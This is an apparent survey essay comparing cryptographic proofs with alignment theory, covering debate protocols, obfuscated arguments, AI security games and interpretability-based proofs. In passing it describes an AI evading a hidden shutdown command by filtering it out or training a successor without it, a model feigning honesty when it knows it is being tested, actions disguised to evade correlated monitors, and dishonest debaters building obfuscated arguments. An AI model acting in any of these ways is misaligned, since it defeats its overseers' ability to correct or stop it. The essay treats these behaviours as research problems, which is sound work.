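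Assumptions about factoring also concern typical cases, since some large numbers are easy to factor. They are good enough for cryptography because the user picks the secret primes at random and the adversary has to attack whatever number results. With an AI model, the adversary usually picks the input. The proposal would still help researchers learn from failures, but it wouldn't let AI developers choose the problem an adversary faces, as cryptographers can.

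### How far the comparison holds

The remaining differences between the two fields have received less attention in the dispute. Where no source is named, the points here are analysis.

Cryptographers design their systems to be analysed, as Daemen and Rijmen did with AES. Training selects a neural network for performance, and nothing in the process makes the result easy to understand. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, has conjectured that when a network has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random network, a short piece of evidence would always let someone confirm it. Aaronson doubts this and suspects that some networks have such properties for reasons nobody could ever work out.

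Omohundro accepts that proofs about large networks may not be worth attempting, and instead wants proofs about the programs and plans the networks produce. That could work well for an AI that writes control software, but less well for one that gives advice or runs a company, because most of its output has no precise specification.

A secret key gives cryptographers another advantage, since a user can publish everything else and still know something the adversary doesn't. Aaronson describes two ways to give AI developers a similar advantage, one of which is watermarking. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and his method makes those choices with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can later recognise the text. Translating the text into another language and back removes the watermark.

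His other example is a secret shutdown command, hidden so well in a model's parameters that even the model can't find it. But the model might still evade the command, for instance by adding a filter that blocks anything resembling a shutdown, or by training a successor that lacks it. Neither kind of key would give an AI the right goals, although a working shutdown command would limit the damage from wrong ones.

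Hardness assumptions are also unusually easy to test, because anyone can try to factor a large number and check the answer by multiplication. Often only the developer has full access to an advanced AI model, and even the developer may misread a good result. Aaronson observes that any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and honest. It may act that way after deployment, or it may have said so only because it knew it was being tested.

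When a security proof is loose, as for Full Domain Hash, cryptographers can compensate with a larger key. For a cipher, ten more key bits make a brute-force attack about a thousand times harder. A comparable improvement in assurance takes AI developers far more work. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million random cases without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion, and the result still doesn't apply to inputs that an adversary chooses.

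Combining safeguards looks like an easier solution, but it relies on the safeguards failing independently. If three monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss only one in a million. But an AI that disguises an action well enough to evade one monitor may well evade them all, especially if the monitors had similar training. The designers of AES also assumed independence, but they included extra rounds as a safety margin. Nobody knows how to add a comparable margin to a set of monitors.

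Finally, cryptographers can usually withdraw a broken design. HAWK's designers did so within a day, before anyone depended on it. Replacing a system already in use takes much longer, and nobody can take back messages that an adversary has recorded and decrypted. A company that notices a problem in time can switch off an AI model running on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose parameters are public. Tegmark and Omohundro note that one of Meta's models leaked within a week of its release to researchers.

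The possibility of an irreversible failure is the best reason to want a proof in advance, but it is also a reason to distrust the first proof offered. The errors that Koblitz and Menezes collected often took years to find, and people could keep using the schemes in the meantime without disaster. Dai wrote in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI* that he expected proofs about AGI to be much more error-prone than proofs in cryptography, and thought researchers would not have decades to correct them.

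## What existing theorems about alignment methods establish, 2018 to 2026

Nobody has a mathematical definition of an AI system that does what people intend, but theorists have proved theorems about alignment methods without one. In most of this work, they treat human judgement as a black box that answers small questions correctly, then ask how a person could use a few of those answers to supervise a system whose work is far too long to check. A smaller group of results concerns the trained network itself.

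### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Training rewards a system only for winning. The hope that this favours honesty depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to determine when this claim is true.

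"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proves a theorem about debates in which a fast computer program replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, there is a fast judge program with which perfect play by the debaters leads to the right answer. The class includes questions that the judge could not settle alone, such as which player wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

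A small example shows where this power comes from. A computation starts with 1 and applies the same rule eight times, multiplying by 3, adding 1 and keeping the last two digits. The correct values are 4, 13, 40, 21, 64, 93, 80 and 41. Alice claims the final value is 50, and Bob disagrees. The judge has time to apply the rule only once.

1. Alice has to state the value after four steps. She says 21, which is correct. Bob accepts it, so her error must come later, and he challenges the second half.
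2. Alice has to state the value after six steps. She says 94, which would lead to 50. The correct value is 93, so Bob challenges the fifth and sixth steps.
3. Alice says that the value after five steps is 64, which is correct, so Bob challenges the sixth step.
4. The judge applies the rule to 64, gets 93 instead of 94, and rules against Alice.

Alice would still have lost if she had lied at other points, because the disputed stretch always begins with a correct value and ends with a false one, so one of its halves must do the same. If Alice had been honest, Bob would have had no false value to challenge, and the judge's one check would have supported her. Each round halves the stretch, so a debate about a million steps takes 20 rounds and one about a billion takes 30, but the judge checks only one step in either case.

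Bob can win only if he knows the correct value at each midpoint. For a computation of 2^100 steps, the debate would take 100 rounds, but no real debater could work out the midpoints. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" for this reason. The theorem applies to perfect players, and training may not produce anything close to them.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a theorem about debaters with realistic limits. In their protocol, one debater writes out a whole argument, the other identifies one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs work roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. If an AI drafted a very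 long contract, for example, a person would judge only one disputed passage.

Competition between the debaters matters because the classic theorems about how a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover become false if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement of whether a clause is fair.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much the judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose the argument is a circuit of simple two-input logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the address of a gate whose output he says is wrong. With a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits, of which 40 are the address and three are the gate's output and inputs.

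Real judges disagree, so the 2023 paper also has a theorem for noisy judgement. In one example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would call it flawed. If the other debater, Bob, objects, the judge polls people, and Alice wins if the result is close to 75%. The theorem guarantees that the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

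The number of human judgements needed depends on how fragile the argument is. If a change of one percentage point in people's answers can change the final result by up to K points, the number of judgements grows as K². K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

The constant factor in front of K² is very large. The protocol in the paper requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 judgements of the disputed step, which is about 20 million when K is 1. Bellare's complaint that engineers can't use asymptotic security proofs applies here too. The constants are probably much larger than necessary, and a version of the theorem that the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different ones.

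Checking the proof by computer does not show that its assumptions hold. The theorem treats people's answers as correct, so if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, the debate will reproduce the mistake. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that Alice can write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The last assumption may fail even when an AI's own reasoning is short. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version that people can follow may be too long for the AI to write down. If its length were the cube of the original's, for instance, a thousand steps would become a billion.

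### Obfuscated arguments

In the eight-step example, Alice never writes out the whole argument, and the debaters expand only the part in dispute. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this method fails as a remedy when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error.

Their simplest illustration uses factoring, the problem behind RSA. Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime. Bob can run a fast test which shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could choose correctly in every round, he could factor the number, so if factoring is as hard as RSA assumes, he can't reliably find the flaw in Alice's argument.

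Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain why his primality test is easier to trust than Alice's search for factors. They were more worried by people's debates about physics problems. They found that for every question they were studying, a dishonest debater could apparently build a false argument that looked like an honest one.

To build the argument, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the debater will almost certainly pick up some false claims and can use them to support nearly anything. Neither side knows which claims are false.

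Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. In one, the debaters had made around 30 claims after expanding less than half the argument. Their largest disagreement over any of the most basic claims was between certainty and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

A judge who checks ten random steps of a 1,000-step argument with one fatal flaw has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust debaters with limited computing power only if the argument is short enough to search or would still hold despite many errors. The 2023 theorem covers the short arguments, since it requires Alice to write everything out.

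### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to cover robust arguments with a protocol that no longer requires Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

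Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. If Alice bets that one of his estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument by giving probabilities that match his uncertainty, even though he can't identify the false claim.

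But he could use the same answer against an honest argument. If all ten claims are true and Alice's conclusion depends on all of them, Bob can still say that exactly one is false. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on each claim, so Alice can win very little from him.

The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. A chain of 200 claims that must all be true has ρ = 200, so Bob can reject the conclusion by doubting each claim by half a percentage point. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of 300 studies show a drug works, and 200 of them do. Overturning the majority means reversing 50 of the 200, so Bob has to doubt each favourable study by 25 percentage points, and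 ρ is only 4. Empirical arguments can often have this form, but long mathematical proofs do not.

The protocol needs stability to accept correct arguments, but not to reject false ones. Alice loses if she has only an unstable argument for a true conclusion, so many correct conclusions may be unusable. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it solved the cases that had worried her, where an honest argument is long and fragile and the debaters have good reason to trust it.

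The bounds are also very loose. Suppose ρ is 2 and Alice splits each claim into ten at each of five levels, producing 100,000 basic claims. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/64. To guarantee that she answers more than 95% of questions correctly, Bob must keep her unearned winnings below about 1/6,400. The proof's upper limit on the size of Bob's program is about 10^19 operations, even ignoring a constant and the length of the question, and each operation may involve running Alice's entire model. Writing out all 100,000 claims would take far less computation. The protocol has an advantage only for much longer arguments, unless someone finds a tighter proof, as Coron did for Full Domain Hash.

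Bob's program may also be impossible to find. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure can't be run and use it only to show that a program of limited size exists. The dispute over Bellare's NMAC theorem concerned a similar problem, because his bound took into account algorithms that exist but that nobody could find.

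The theorem is also limited to average payoffs over a fixed distribution of questions. It shows that a prover who plays the game nearly as well as possible will usually answer correctly, but it does not guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. An adversary who chose the questions could favor those the prover answers incorrectly.

An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and repaired it with the definition above. The error lasted a short time compared with those in the flawed cryptographic proofs that Koblitz and Menezes collected.

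Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether training produces the behaviour that the theorem shows the prover-estimator game rewards. The language models they trained to play the game settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes play once the players have found nearly optimal strategies. Larger models or better training might produce such strategies. But an alignment method has to work on the systems that training produces, and the evidence on that so far is discouraging.

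### Checking one AI without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is honest. They prefer to have a single AI convince the judge. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that no method of this kind can work efficiently for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the judge has to check them all.

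Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the answers changed. Suppose that fraction is 1%. If the AI has falsified more than 1% of the human judgements it cites, a judge who rechecks 500 at random has less than a 1% chance of missing all the false ones. If it has falsified fewer, the result is still correct. Most of the paper deals with the harder problem that later questions can depend on earlier answers, so the judge must also confirm that the AI asked the right questions.

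This condition excludes nearly the same arguments as stability does. Chen and colleagues think it is reasonable where people are the black box, because a conclusion that a few human errors could reverse has little value. They suggest making conclusions more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help with random errors, but not with a mistake that most people make.

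Some of their protocols are secure against any cheating AI. The more efficient ones are secure only against a cheating AI with limited computing power, so an AI that could break the underlying cryptography might convince the judge of something false.

### Security games for AI

All the theorems so far are about methods of supervision. Villa, Durak and colleagues instead define what it would mean for an AI system to be secure, using a game like those cryptographers use for encryption and signatures.

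Their definition uses a rule, φ, to determine whether a system's output is acceptable given the prompt and its context. A system is p-complete if its output is acceptable with probability at least p when nobody interferes. In the security game, an adversary has specified powers, such as seeing the model's parameters, tampering with its training data or adding text to its context, and wins if the output breaks the rule. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus 1 − p, the failure rate that the definition already tolerates. If a system is 0.99-complete and an adversary makes it fail 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.29.

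The game excludes trivial wins, such as when an adversary who controls all the training data teaches a model that elephants fly and then asks it whether they do. A second rule determines which wins are trivial.

Villa and colleagues also state a theorem about combining two systems. One proposes answers that meet part of the rule, such as helpfulness, and the other, a filter, rejects any that fail the rest, such as harmlessness. If both systems are complete and secure, so is the combination. This could let developers work on the two parts separately, but they would still need a secure filter, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to build one.

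The definition is useful for stating exactly which attacks a claim covers, which published defences for language models often leave vague. But it doesn't specify φ. Villa and colleagues write that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for a general-purpose system, and that in practice the provider decides what counts as acceptable. In the encryption game, by contrast, anyone can check whether the adversary guessed the coin toss. Until someone specifies φ for a particular use, the definition can't be used to show whether a real model is secure.

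### Impossibility results

Theorists have also tried to prove that some kinds of assurance cannot be achieved. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are limits on what any efficient filter outside a model can guarantee.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broader claim, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that every set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n" and shows that for some forbidden prompts the statement is true but the guardrails cannot prove it.

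The theorem concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. A filter can block a request without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would stop every harmful one, so the broad conclusion that no filter can do this is wrong as stated. The mistake is in the interpretation of the theorem, one of the five places where Koblitz and Menezes found that a security proof can fail. The theorem doesn't show that guardrails are impossible to perfect, though they may well be.

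### The no-coincidence conjecture

Other researchers want to prove properties of a network from its parameters, most of all that no input makes it do something terrible. One bad input refutes such a claim, but confirming it could require trying every input. The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture, which Paul Christiano proposed, concerns whether there is always a shorter way to confirm it.

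In Aaronson's precise version, a network takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers, and an input is "bad" if it makes all n numbers negative. If n is 10, there are 2^20 possible inputs, or about a million. In a network with random parameters, each output is negative about half the time, so an input is bad with probability of about 1/1,024, and one would expect roughly a thousand bad inputs. Having none would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the network's structure explained it.

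The conjecture is that whenever a network has no bad inputs, a short piece of evidence exists that lets someone check this quickly and with high confidence. The checker may make mistakes, but it must reject nearly all random networks. The evidence would be a kind of explanation, showing which part of the network's structure prevents bad outputs.

Cryptographers know how to hide a program's workings from anyone who reads its code, which gives some grounds for Aaronson's suspicion that such networks would usually have no short explanation. But nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

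Christiano first stated the question for random circuits because many random neural networks give almost the same output for every input, which makes the question trivial or impossible to answer. Aaronson and John Dunbar worked out when this happens in networks that are much wider than they are deep. The question makes sense if the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input averages zero when the inputs are normally distributed. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet this condition, but it does after subtracting a suitable constant.

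Even a proof of the conjecture would fall well short of assurance for a real model. It would show that the evidence exists but not how to find it, and developers would still have to define what counts as a bad output. The Alignment Research Center has recently worked on a more modest problem, estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. Knowing the average wouldn't rule out rare disasters, but researchers can easily test whether such an estimate is accurate.

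### Compact proofs and the limits of explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of actual trained networks. Their proofs used explanations from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's parameters produce its behaviour. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it.

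The networks were tiny, with fewer than 10,000 parameters. Each received four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The longest proof ran the network on all 64^4 inputs, about 17 million, and established an accuracy above 99%. The networks had learned to pay most attention to the largest number and copy it. A proof that used this fact needed to check only combinations of three numbers, about 262,000 cases, and still guaranteed an accuracy above 90%. Proofs that used further shortcuts guaranteed lower accuracy, and the weakest guaranteed less than 50%.

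The guarantees weakened because the explanations were incomplete. Every network also contained small irregularities that no explanation covered. A proof has to allow for all of these pushing the answer in the wrong direction, although in practice they mostly cancel out. The errors compound through the network, much as the ranges in formal verification widen with every layer.

Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Checking their proofs took about a third as long as trying every input, and the proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier published explanations of the same kind of network. Trying to write a proof exposed gaps in explanations that had looked convincing, which Koblitz and Menezes count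 among the benefits of proofs in cryptography.

These theorems apply to the trained network's actual parameters, so they avoid the gap between ideal debaters and real ones. But they concern tasks with an exact right answer and few enough possible inputs for a computer to try them all. A language model has far more inputs and parameters, and few of its tasks have a single correct output.

A model's developers would also need a nearly complete explanation of how it works. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to obtain. His team has shifted towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One promising approach translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable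 enough to be the main defence.

A partial explanation can be very useful to a monitor, which only has to detect some signs of trouble, but it is much less useful in a proof, which must assume the worst about everything left unexplained. If researchers understood 90% of a large model's behaviour, the other 10% could still reduce the guaranteed accuracy to nearly zero. Lindsey's report is evidence of what one well-equipped team has managed so far, and no theorem shows that large networks lack short explanations. But for now, compact proofs offer no practical way to establish that a frontier model is safe.
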